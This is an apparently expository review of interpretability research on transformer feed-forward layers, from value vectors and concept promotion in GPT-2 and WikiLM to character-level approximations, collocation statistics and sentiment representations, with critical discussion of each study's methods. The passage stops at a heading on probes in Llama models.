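FeedForward(x) = m₁·v₁ + m₂·v₂ + … + b, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

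The fixed vector b is a bias. Some papers omit it, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes it in the sum. Only the activations depend on the text, so one can inspect the value vectors without running the model. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 value vectors in each of its 12 layers, about 37,000 in all.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out how a single term of this sum changes a prediction. The dot product of a value vector v with the unembedding vector of a token w gives the token a score, s(w). Adding m·v to the stream adds m·s(w) to the token's logit. The softmax takes the exponential of every logit, which turns the addition into a multiplication:

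new probability of w = old probability of w × exp(m·s(w)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(m·s) over the vocabulary, weighted by the old probabilities, so it is the same for every token. The value vector fixes the ranking of the scores, and the activation only scales them. A negative activation, which GPT-2's activation function allows, also reverses the ranking.

A positive score raises a token's probability only when exp(m·s(w)) is larger than Z, although Geva and colleagues write that it does so without this condition. Suppose *coffee* has a probability of 0.5, *tea* 0.1 and all other words 0.4 together. If one term adds 2 to the logit of *coffee*, 1 to that of *tea* and nothing to the rest, Z is 4.37, and the probability of *tea* falls from 0.10 to 0.06 even though its logit went up. A vector that gives drinks in general positive scores can therefore still lower the probability of most drinks.

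The formula also ignores normalisation. To see whether this matters, Geva and colleagues compared the 30 highest-scoring tokens of every GPT-2 value vector with and without it. On average, the two lists shared 23 or 24 tokens (an intersection-over-union of 64.5%). Random vectors gave almost no overlap. Dividing by a single number can't reorder tokens, so the differences must come from the other steps of the normalisation, such as its learned scaling. Normalisation changes about a fifth of each list, but a theme that many of the tokens share would probably survive.

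### Next words and topics in WikiLM

Two years earlier, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had studied the feed-forward part of WikiLM in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. WikiLM is a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. They first asked what activates a neuron. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns shared by at least three of those passages. The students found at least one such pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to passages that ended in *substitutes*. In layers 10 to 16, the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows.

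These patterns describe the text that activates a neuron, but not how the neuron then affects the prediction. To examine that effect, the 2020 study compared the top-scoring token of each value vector with the word that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

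This is thousands of times better than chance, but more than 96% of the vectors had no match. The researchers also looked at the 100 vectors that put the most probability on their top token, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the neuron's top 50 passages continued with that token. One vector's top token was *part*, which came next in 92% of its neuron's top passages, as in "owing in large part". Another's was *line*, as in "ship of the line".

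A near-synonym of *part* or *line* would be wrong in these phrases, so the vectors seem to supply a single word. The selection favours such cases, since a vector that spread its scores evenly over 50 related words would not have been among the 100 chosen. Still, the examples show that some upper-layer neurons act on individual tokens.

### The annotation study

In 2022, Geva and colleagues suggested instead that value vectors in all layers represent general concepts "rather than prioritizing specific tokens". They sampled ten vectors per layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2, and gave graduate students the top 30 tokens of each. The students looked for patterns that covered at least four tokens, described them and classed them as semantic (mammals, for instance) or syntactic (past-tense verbs). WikiLM had a third class for names, because names make up much of its vocabulary.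 Annotating a vector took 8.5 minutes on average.

In GPT-2, one vector's top tokens included *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers* and *sushi*. Another vector had units and amounts such as *kg*, *percent*, *yards* and *pounds*, and a third had *which*, *whose*, *whom* and similar words. Annotators found an average of 1.1 patterns per vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, and most of the tokens they matched to patterns belonged to semantic ones.

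They also annotated ten complete feed-forward updates per layer, and random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The table gives the share of top-30 tokens that matched a pattern.

| | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole updates, without stopword patterns | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole updates, all patterns | 46% | 39.4% |

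Stopwords are very common words such as *the* and *of*, and here the term also covers punctuation. Counting them makes almost no difference for individual value vectors.

The percentages are shares of tokens, not of vectors. GPT-2's 36.7% means that on average 11 of a vector's 30 top tokens fitted some pattern. The results for random vectors show how readily people find patterns in a list of words. But the totals understate how much real and random vectors differ in meaning. All the patterns in WikiLM's random vectors were names, and in GPT-2 only 4% of the random vectors' tokens matched a semantic pattern, compared with 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens.

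Geva and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because annotators see the tokens without context and miss patterns that need specialist knowledge. That is reasonable, but labelling errors can also make the measured rate too high. The paper prints one complete annotation, of a vector from layer 6 of WikiLM. In it, 24 of the 30 words are labelled "positions/directions", including *front*, *north* and *Then*. The second pattern, "naming", covers only *Name*, *surname* and *name*, one word short of the minimum of four.

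A concept here can include opposites, as the first pattern does with *front* and *rear*. A vector that raised *wonderful* and *awful* together would also express a concept, perhaps "opinions", but it wouldn't move the prediction towards either sentiment.

A bigger problem for the claim about specific tokens is that annotators saw only the order of the tokens. Suppose one vector adds 5 to the logits of twelve drinks, while another adds 10 to *coffee* and 1 to the other eleven. The same twelve words are at the top for both vectors, but the first makes every drink about 150 times as likely relative to unrelated words, while the second makes *coffee* about 22,000 times as likely and *tea* less than 3 times. The study therefore shows that related tokens tend to score highly together, but not that the vectors raise their scores by similar amounts. Publishing the scores alongside the ranks would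 allow readers to check this.

### Why the sum looks different from its parts

Whole updates score below random vectors in the table when stopword patterns are excluded, because stopwords and punctuation took up 34.2% of the top places in GPT-2's updates and 19.7% in WikiLM's, leaving fewer places for other patterns. Of the remaining places, about 18% in GPT-2 and 25% in WikiLM matched a pattern, which is close to the rates for random vectors. The updates are therefore not random, since common words fill many of their top places, but their other top places match patterns about as often as would happen by chance.

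Common words can rank highest in the combined output even when each value vector promotes a different theme. In a hypothetical case, ten value vectors are active, and each adds 4 to the logits of its own theme's words and 1 to the logits of *the* and *of*. Each vector has a clear theme when read separately. In the sum, however, each theme word gains only 4, while *the* and *of* gain 10 because all ten vectors promote them slightly.

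Real updates combine far more than ten vectors. In WikiLM, the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In every layer, the output's top token differed from the top token of every individual value vector in at least about 68% of cases. The 2022 study measured each value vector's contribution as its activation times its length. The ten largest contributions typically made up about 5% of the total, although they exceeded 10% in some layers.

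In the invented example, the sum still contains the ten themes. A word from any of them has gained 4 over a word from none, which is a category-level shift even though it doesn't reach the top of the list. With enough themes, almost every word would belong to one and the shifts would largely cancel. Tokens below rank 30 would show which case is closer to GPT-2, but the annotation study didn't cover them. The low figure for whole updates is therefore good evidence against reading a layer's meaning from its top tokens, but weak evidence that the layer doesn't promote some themes over others.

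### Promotion and elimination

An update can move a token to the top of the prediction by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other tokens. To find out which is more common, Geva and colleagues ran 2,000 Wikipedia sentences through WikiLM and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. They looked at saturation events, in which a feed-forward update moves the model's eventual answer into first place, where it stays, and elimination events, in which the leading token drops out of first place. For each event, they recorded the highest, mean and lowest score that the ten largest terms gave to the token entering or leaving first place.

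| | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, token reaches first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM, token reaches first place | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Winning tokens got a high score from at least one vector, while losing tokens got a mean score near zero. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens, and that losing tokens fall in rank because others overtake them. In the last few layers of both models, however, some large terms sharply lowered the leading token's score.

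GPT-2 does show a contrast between tokens that rose and tokens that fell, but some contrast was inevitable because the researchers selected the events on that basis. The word "promotion" is harder to justify, because only differences between logits matter and the zero point of the scores is therefore arbitrary. If each vector gave every token one point less, the tokens that fell would seem to have been pushed down. To distinguish promotion from suppression, one would need to compare each token's score with those of its rivals.

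The test also tracks one token at a time. In the paper's illustration, *dog* rises from third to first in a list that contains only animals before and after the update. That would be promotion of a token within a category, but the table's scores would look much the same if *dog* had overtaken *the*.

### Turning on polite words

If value vectors promote concepts, activating suitable ones should change the text the model generates. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2's value vectors for words like *safe* and *peace* and picked ten by hand in under five minutes. The top tokens of one were *transparency*, *disclosure*, *humility* and *accountability*, while those of another were nearly all forms of *thank*. They then fixed the activations of all ten at 3, a high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text.

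The share of continuations that an automatic classifier rated toxic fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the toxic share only to 46.9%.

The most useful comparison is with ten other vectors, which the researchers drew at random from those whose top tokens the classifier rated as harmless. Activating these reduced toxic continuations only to 52.7%. Most lists of 30 tokens are presumably harmless, so these vectors are close to an arbitrary sample, and their weaker effect suggests that the themes of the hand-picked vectors mattered. However, the hand-picked vectors also disturbed the model more, with a perplexity of 25.3 against 23.8, which may explain part of their advantage.

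The experiment supports the idea that these vectors can steer text by theme. It is weaker evidence of what they do normally, because no ordinary prompt holds ten such neurons at 3 for every token. A classifier's result on 20 generated tokens also doesn't show whether the vectors made polite words more likely as a group or a few words like *thanks* in particular.

The changes that training makes to a model's weights can also be linked to themes. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then multiplied the changes in its weights by the embedding matrix. The top tokens were words that express opinions about films. However, these changes came from training on classification, not next-token prediction.

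### GPT-2's last feed-forward layer

The last feed-forward layer is the easiest to study because only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow it, so no later layer can use, cancel or compensate for what it adds. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) examined all 3,072 neurons in this layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and assigned a role to 27 of them.

Twenty of the 27 neurons matter mainly on the 11% of tokens where one indicator neuron is strongly active, which tend to be word pieces and other tokens where the model is unsure. Five of these neurons almost always fire together and push towards *the*, *in*, *and*, *a* and the comma. They make up 54% of the output's size on these tokens, but removing them raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Ten others, which make up 23%, mostly make wrong candidates less likely, and removing them raised perplexity by 1.3%.

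The five neurons are a concrete example of a pattern from the annotation study, which used the same 12-layer model and found common words dominating whole updates. They promote a whole category of words, but a grammatical one. They also show that the size of a contribution is a poor guide to its importance. This is a reason for caution about the promotion results, which cover only the ten largest terms in each layer.

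Balogh then tested whether the layer supplies facts. The test added up the contributions of the unnamed neurons for 160 prompts with a factual answer and checked where the answer ranked. The answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts. After "300,000 km per", *second* ranked first, but for the capital of France, *Paris* ranked 6,092nd. None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten.

For a prompt about astronauts landing on something in 1969, the stream already predicted *moon* before the last feed-forward part. The five neurons shifted the prediction towards *the*, and the remaining neurons brought it back to *moon*. Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. Balogh concludes that the layer amplifies or suppresses signals that are already in the stream.

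The evidence for that conclusion is fairly good. Balogh also holds that the signals come from attention. This is less certain, because the stream at that point also contains the output of 11 earlier feed-forward parts. Balogh accepts an earlier finding that feed-forward parts in middle layers promote the correct attributes of a subject, and suggests that the last one works differently because it receives a nearly finished prediction. A survey of the other layers found no comparable set of neurons.

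Whether the last layer helps depends on the token. Seven further neurons are active on most ordinary text, and Balogh counted how many of them fired. The layer raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.187 on average when none fired, and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven did. Even with all seven firing, the layer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times, though Balogh calls the layer counterproductive in this case.

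The result depends on how changes in probability are measured. A drop from 0.90 to 0.85 affects average probability more than a rise from 0.01 to 0.05, but the rise counts for nearly 30 times as much on the logarithmic scale used to calculate perplexity. Balogh leaves open how skipping the layer on these tokens would affect perplexity.

Balogh could not interpret about 3,040 of the neurons individually. The annotation study found recognisable patterns in GPT-2's value vectors in every layer, but it used a different standard. A neuron can have 11 related words among its top 30 and still have no identifiable function in the model's predictions. Balogh's results also come from one model and one kind of text.

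### Parts that are not neurons

Neurons may also be the wrong units to interpret. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) argue that most neurons mix several concepts, and they try to separate these concepts using the whole vocabulary instead of the top 30 tokens. They measure kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close together. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the median kurtosis of value vectors that earlier work had linked to a single concept was higher than the kurtosis of 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

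Their method rotates a neuron's weight vector towards directions of higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, up to 50 times per vector. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they checked the results by generating text to fit the description of each direction. This text activated the neuron more than neutral text did in 46% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The test shows what activates a neuron, not which tokens it promotes.

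A search for high kurtosis favours narrow groups of tokens over broad categories, and single tokens most of all, unless the penalty offsets this preference. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a vector that raises 50 synonyms equally and leaves all other tokens unchanged has a kurtosis of about 1,000, while a vector that raises only one token has a kurtosis of about 50,000.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, rather than starting from neurons. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. In the second feed-forward matrix, the output direction acts as a value vector, but a piece can draw on many neurons. Training encouraged pieces that can be removed in any combination when they aren't needed for a prediction.

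In one unusually clear case, two feed-forward pieces select a token within a category, while the prediction of the category comes from elsewhere. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, and these two pieces, in the third and fourth layers, contribute most to it. Removing both cuts the probability to 0.046, but much of the difference goes to other closing marks such as ")", so the model still predicts a closing mark without favoring the right one.

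Feed-forward layers and attention contribute differently in "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives *her* a probability of 0.586 after *lost*. A feed-forward component in the third layer seems to respond to the verb and make pronouns in general more likely. Attention in the last layer adds the information that the subject is female, and removing one of its components changed the top prediction to *his*.

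The two-pathway account is incomplete. Six pieces gave *her* a probability of 0.895 when the researchers switched off all the others. But when they searched for the most damaging way to leave the others partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443 in the same kind of test. Many of the additional pieces presumably suppress competing predictions, which this account omits.

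Braun and colleagues also edited a piece directly. Several feed-forward pieces in the third layer are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. One of these pieces promoted a range of emoticon endings. The researchers replaced the direction it writes with the unembedding direction of the token *o*, so that it promoted only that token but was still active in the same contexts. The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. A conventional fine-tuning method did the same with fewer side effects when given 947 examples, and the researchers say they chose a favourable case.

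## Surface patterns in a six-block character model

Another way to describe what a feed-forward layer does with a prompt is to find many stretches of training text for which it adds nearly the same vector. What those stretches have in common is a clue to what the layer detected, and the text that followed them is a clue to what it predicted. Shyam Pather (2024), in *Beyond Self-Attention*, tried this on a model small enough to allow comparisons with its entire training text.

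The model has 10.8 million parameters, a stream 384 numbers wide and six layers, which Pather calls blocks. It is based on a tutorial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and was trained on 40,000 lines of Shakespeare's plays, about 1.1 million characters. Each token is one of 65 characters. After an hour of training, the model produced text that looks like a play and uses mostly real English words but makes no sense.

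This model predicts single characters, so it can hardly show whether a layer favours words that share a theme. If a block raises the logit for *o* after "my l", the word could be *lord*, *love* or *lowly*, and the logits can't distinguish them. But the model can show what kinds of context a block treats alike.

### From a prompt to a class of strings

Pather approximated the model's predictions in four steps:

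1. Run a ten-character prompt through the model and record each block's feed-forward output at the last character.
2. For each block, find the ten-character strings in the training text whose feed-forward outputs point in nearly the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity, with a minimum for each block.
3. Count which characters follow those strings in the training text.
4. Multiply each block's counts by a weight, add up the six blocks and divide by the total, which gives a probability distribution.

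The training text contains 858,923 different strings of ten characters. For the prompt "And only l", 94 of them passed a threshold of 0.95 in the first block. All 94 end in "y l", and about a third end in "ly l". They include "hen they l", "at Henry l", "Thursday l" and " ghastly l". The strings share a spelling pattern but no meaning or part of speech. Those that end in "they l" probably continue with a verb, and those that end in "my l" with a noun.

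Yet the characters that follow them are a good guide to the model's prediction:

| Next character | Model | 94 strings (threshold 0.95) | 612 strings (threshold 0.90) | All six blocks, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.251 | 0.363 |
| *o* | 0.204 | 0.250 | 0.584 | 0.265 |
| *a* | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.095 | 0.213 |
| *e* | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.066 | 0.147 |

Pather measured the match with the Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q, with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ for character i,

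H(P, Q) = √( ½ · sum of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² over all characters )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Because of the square roots, a change from 0 to 0.01 adds about 200 times as much to the sum as a change from 0.50 to 0.51. If one distribution gives two characters probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other swaps them, the distance is 0.014. For "And only l", the distance between the model's prediction and the counts from the 94 strings is 0.07.

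The result depends on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.90 brought in 612 strings and made *o* by far the most likely letter, perhaps because many of the new strings ended in "my l", which Shakespeare often continues as *my lord*. Raising it above 0.95 also made the match worse, and the four letters became almost equally likely.

The first block alone poorly matched the model's prediction for "hing tremb". The model gave *l* a probability of 0.999, but the distribution from the 57 similar strings was 0.543 for *e*, 0.343 for *l* and 0.114 for *r*, a distance of 0.63 from the model's. These letters fit *remember*, *tremble* and *embrace*, so the first block had probably grouped the prompt with strings that share only its last two or three letters. With all six blocks, the distance fell to 0.02.

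### Adding the later blocks

Pather set the thresholds and weights by trial and error, and an attempt to learn the weights automatically did no better. The table lists the thresholds and weights alongside the results of two tests of the blocks themselves. The removal column gives the average Hellinger distance between the normal prediction and the prediction without that block's feed-forward output. The last column gives the share of prompts that passed a test of the output's direction, described below.

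| Block | Threshold | Similar strings for "And only l" | Weight | Effect of removal | Passed direction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 94 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 47 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 108 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 175 | 6 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2,237 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 82% |

The weights multiply raw counts, so a block with more strings has more influence. If each string counts for one continuation, the fifth block supplies about 84% of the total for "And only l", the fourth about 13%, and the first less than 0.1%. The 94 strings that end in "y l" are the clearest part of the study, but they have almost no effect on the combined approximation.

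Pather reports how many strings there were in the fourth and fifth blocks but doesn't list them, so we can't tell whether they also look like spelling patterns. The best thresholds for these blocks were lower, which Pather takes as a sign that some blocks map a prompt to a broader class of strings. A broader class could still depend on spelling, for example on whether certain positions hold vowels or capitals. For "hing tremb", the later blocks evidently separated *tremble* from *remember*, which requires more letters but no knowledge of what either word means.

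### How good the approximation is

Across 20,000 prompts from the training text, the average distance between the approximation and the model was 0.17. The best match had a distance of 0.001, and the worst had a distance of 0.999, meaning almost no overlap.

For comparison, Pather trained the same model three more times from different random starting weights. These copies differed from the original by about 0.11 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The approximation's average distance of 0.17 is nearly 60% larger, which is a clear difference given 20,000 prompts. Pather considers most of the approximation's error acceptable noise because 0.17 is within one standard deviation of 0.11, but that standard deviation measures how much the distance varies between prompts, not how uncertain the averages are.

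The test is also somewhat lenient. Every prompt is itself a string in the training text, so its feed-forward output matches itself exactly and its true continuation is always among the counts. A helpful baseline would be to count what follows the prompt's last three or four characters in the training text. If those counts came equally close to the model's predictions, the match would be weak evidence about the feed-forward outputs.

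Such counts also match many predictions of word-level models. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Timothy Nguyen, 2024) described a transformer's predictions with rules that use only the last few tokens. Each rule keeps some of these tokens, drops others and replaces others with a wildcard, then counts what followed the resulting pattern in the training data. There are 378 different rules for up to seven tokens. The best-fitting rule gave the same top token as the model for 79% of predictions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% on Wikipedia. The main TinyStories model had 160 million parameters.

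These figures come from looking at each prediction first and then choosing the rule that fits it best. Timothy Nguyen therefore calls the result a description and not an explanation, because an explanation would have to predict in advance which rule applies. The same distinction applies to Pather's classes, although there the model's own activations determine which strings are selected.

### Whether the model works like the approximation

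Pather goes further and suggests that the model does something like the approximation. On this account, a block's feed-forward output is a compressed version of the counts and moves the stream towards the characters that followed similar strings.

To test this, Pather needed a direction in the stream for each character. To find each one, Pather put a random vector in place of the final stream, adjusted it until the model gave nearly all the probability to that character, repeated this many times, and took the main direction the resulting vectors shared. Comparing a block's output with these directions is similar to direct logit attribution. For example, the sixth block's output for "med me Aut" was closest to the directions for *o* and *h*, the same two characters predicted from the similar strings.

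A prompt passed the test if all the characters that made up 90% of the class's prediction ranked in the upper half of the 65 characters by similarity to the block's output. In the sixth block, 82% of prompts passed, compared with 50% in the first (see table). In a simulation with random similarities, only 16% to 21% passed. So the outputs tend to point towards the characters that follow similar strings, but ranking in the upper half is a weak requirement, and Pather concedes that the numbers are "not a slam dunk".

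The resemblance may not extend to how the blocks combine, because the approximation averages probability distributions while the model adds vectors. Adding vectors is close to adding logits, which amounts to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them. Suppose one block's counts give three characters probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and another's give 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. Averaging gives the middle character 0.49, while multiplying and rescaling gives it 0.92. The model can therefore make a confident prediction from blocks that each narrow the choice only a little, but an average can't be more confident than the most confident distribution in it.

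The weights also don't match the effects of removing each block's feed-forward output. Removing the first block's output changed the prediction far more than removing any other, yet its weight is only 0.01. The second and sixth blocks have the same weight, although removing either one's output had a slightly larger effect than removing the fifth's, which has a weight of 6. The weights therefore show which classes of strings are useful for matching the final prediction, not how much each block contributes to it, since a block can matter a great deal by preparing the stream for later blocks.

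When Pather left out attention in a similar way, the prediction changed much less, by 0.11 for the first block and by 0.03 to 0.09 for the others. But the feed-forward part of the same block still received the attention output before Pather removed it from the stream. The result supports an approximation that uses only feed-forward outputs, but it doesn't show that attention is unimportant. The first block can only get the information that the letter before " l" was a *y* through attention.

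A block can act through a class of contexts that look alike, and that class can predict what comes next. In the only block whose strings we can inspect, the contexts in the class shared a spelling pattern.

### Collocations in a word-level model

Word-level models also rely heavily on which tokens occur together. The main early evidence comes from Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*. They split the final logits by input token instead of by layer:

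logits = contribution of token 1 + … + contribution of token i + b

As in direct logit attribution, they kept the normalisation divisors at their recorded values. They did the same with the attention weights, and replaced each neuron's activation function with its tangent line at the value the neuron took. This makes the network linear, so each token's embedding can pass through it separately. The vector b collects the constants that belong to no particular token. The sum is exact for that run.

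They then subtracted each word's contribution and defined the word's importance as the resulting drop in the log probability of the next word. This isn't the same as deleting the word from the text, because the recorded attention weights and slopes partly depended on that word.

Oh and Schuler applied the method to OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, and found the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words. They used regression to see what predicted its importance. One candidate was pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

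PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

They calculated it for adjacent words and for words in the same document. The other candidates were whether the two words had a direct grammatical relation and whether they referred to the same thing.

PMI for adjacent words improved the regression most, followed by PMI for documents, grammatical relations and, far behind, shared reference. Oh and Schuler concluded that the model relies mainly on collocations, words that tend to occur together, such as *wedding* and *groom* or *medical* and *hospital*. PMI's lead over grammatical relations is smaller than this ranking suggests, since the standardised coefficients in the final regression were 1.22 and 1.29 for the two kinds of PMI and 1.06 for grammatical relations. The order in which predictors are added also affects the ranking, because the first is credited with any improvement it shares with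 the others.

Repetition also mattered. When the model predicted a singular proper noun, the most important context word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person or thing in 61% of cases. For personal pronouns the figure was 27%, lower than the 37% expected from always choosing the most recent pronoun. When the model appears to be keeping track of a person, it may therefore often be copying a name.

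The finding that collocation matters most isn't evidence against a role for meaning, because PMI across documents is close to a measure of shared topic, and pairs like *wedding* and *groom* or *medical* and *hospital* are related in meaning. The method also tracks only the word that came next, so we can't tell whether *medical* raised *hospital* alone or *clinic* and *surgery* too. We also can't tell which layers were responsible, because each contribution runs through the whole network.

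In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) treated similarity of meaning as a separate predictor and examined more than 1,400 training checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words. They measured similarity by comparing the word's vector in a separate model, fastText, with the average vector of the context.

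These are correlations, and "up to" refers to the best case among many checkpoints. The predictors also overlap. One version of the similarity measure correlated at 0.67 to 0.69 with the logarithm of word frequency, so a model that just assigned higher probabilities to common words would seem to favor words that fit the context. Michaelov and colleagues say there is no direct evidence yet that similarity of meaning causes the predictions.

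### How counts can produce meaning

A recent theory explains how associations in meaning could grow out of counts. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out mathematically what a transformer without feed-forward parts learns at the start of training. They kept only the largest term of each weight update and found that the weights are combinations of three statistics of the training text:

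- The bigram statistic measures which tokens directly follow a given token. In TinyStories, *red* goes with *ball*, *truck* and *balloon*.
- The interchangeability statistic measures which tokens tend to follow the same words, so that one could replace another. *Happy* goes with *sad*, *excited* and *angry*.
- The context statistic measures which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. *Fish* goes with *pond*, *lake* and *boat*.

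Interchangeability is the least obvious of these. Leaving out a correction term, the score for tokens a and b is

P(a) · P(b) · sum over all tokens k of P(k came before a) · P(k came before b)

In an invented example, the word before *happy* is *very* 60% of the time and *was* 40%. The word before *sad* is *very* 50% of the time and *was* 50%, and the word before *truck* is *red* 90% of the time and *was* 10%. Multiplying the probabilities for each shared preceding word and adding the products gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50 for *happy* and *sad*, but only 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for *happy* and *truck*. The calculation groups the two emotion words using only the words that precede them, without any information about emotions.

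The attention part combines these statistics. In the theory, a context word first raises the scores of tokens that tend to appear after it, and then the scores of tokens interchangeable with those. For example, *pond* raises the score of *fish* and, to a lesser extent, of other words that occur in the same places as *fish*, even if they never appeared near *pond* in training. This shift across a group of words comes entirely from counting. The group may be very broad, since many nouns follow *the* and *little*.

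Im and colleagues checked the theory on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a small learning rate, the weights matched the predicted ones almost perfectly (cosine similarity above 0.998). With a learning rate ten times as high, the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100. By then the model's loss had fallen from 8.00 (equivalent to guessing evenly among all 3,000 words) to 5.35 (equivalent to guessing among about 210), so the theory describes a model that is still poor at predicting text.

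The paper also compares the theory with Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers and does have feed-forward parts. During the first 512 training steps, the associations between tokens in its layers initially agreed strongly with the theory, then diverged from it, starting with the earlier layers. The theory gives every layer the same starting point, so it can't explain how layers come to do different things in a trained model.

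In the first block of Pather's character model, "they l" and "Henry l" have similar effects because similar letters follow them. A word-level model can likewise treat *tired dog*, *brown dog* and *furry dog* alike because similar words follow them. Timothy Nguyen describes the wildcards in n-gram rules as a crude way to capture this similarity. The first grouping seems based on spelling and the second on meaning, but both can come from the same kind of learning applied to different tokens.

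Category-level and token-level shifts still differ, however the model learned them. A layer that has stored only the pair *medical* and *hospital* will not make *clinic* more likely, but a layer that has also learned which words are interchangeable will. Testing a context word with related words that never occurred near it in training would separate the two cases better than checking whether predictions follow the text's statistics.

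Grouping words by interchangeability also fails to separate them by sentiment, because positive and negative words such as *happy* and *sad* can both follow *very* or *was*. To favour one over the other, a model has to use the wider context, where *party* and *smiled* may tend to come before *happy*, and *lost* and *cried* before *sad*.

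## Sentiment: where it can be read and where it changes the output

To make *happy* more likely than *sad*, a model needs information about whether the text so far is positive or negative. Researchers have used plots and probes, which only read the activations, to find this information in small models. Others have changed the activations and measured the effect, though not always on next-token predictions.

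### Nine adjectives in an eight-layer model

In *Simple Idea Discovery in a Minimalist LLM Architecture Implementation*, Chihaia, Trocan and Leon (2025) built a 30.7-million-parameter model with a stream 512 numbers wide and eight layers of eight attention heads each. They trained it on about 11 billion tokens of web text, then gave it nine sentences of the form "The team's performance was [adjective]". The adjectives ran from *terrible*, *bad* and *poor* through *average* and *decent* to *good*, *great*, *excellent* and *outstanding*.

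To compare the sentences, they plotted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts in two dimensions. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which points vary most, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep neighbouring points together but can distort larger distances.

In the early layers, the feed-forward outputs showed no visible order. By layers 5 and 6, PCA placed the nine points nearly on a straight line from negative to positive, and in the last layers the points split into a positive and a negative cluster. Attention head 7 in layer 1 gave a weak early signal, and head 0 in layer 4 gave a much sharper one. After that, several heads shared the signal. Chihaia and colleagues conclude that the concept of sentiment isn't present at first and forms gradually across the layers.

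The ordered line is real evidence if the order is close to exact. Nine words in random order along an axis would match the sentiment scale perfectly, in either direction, only once in 181,440 tries on average. But rough matches are much more common, and anyone who looks at many layers, heads and plotting methods will probably find a few striking plots by chance. The share of the variation that lies along the line also matters, because even with nine random points in 512 dimensions, the first PCA axis would account for about 15%.

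*Poor*, *average*, *good* and *excellent* are steps on common rating scales, so the line could reflect grades instead of sentiment in general. Adding words like *cruel* and *joyful* would help distinguish these explanations, and testing nine colour words would show how much structure appears in words without sentiment.

The plots also provide little evidence about prediction. The model can't attend to later tokens, so it processes the nine sentences identically until it reaches the adjective. Every difference in the plots therefore comes from a sentiment word that the model has just read. Testing whether *outstanding* then makes other positive words more likely, as a group or individually, would require looking at the logits.

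### Probes on three Llama models

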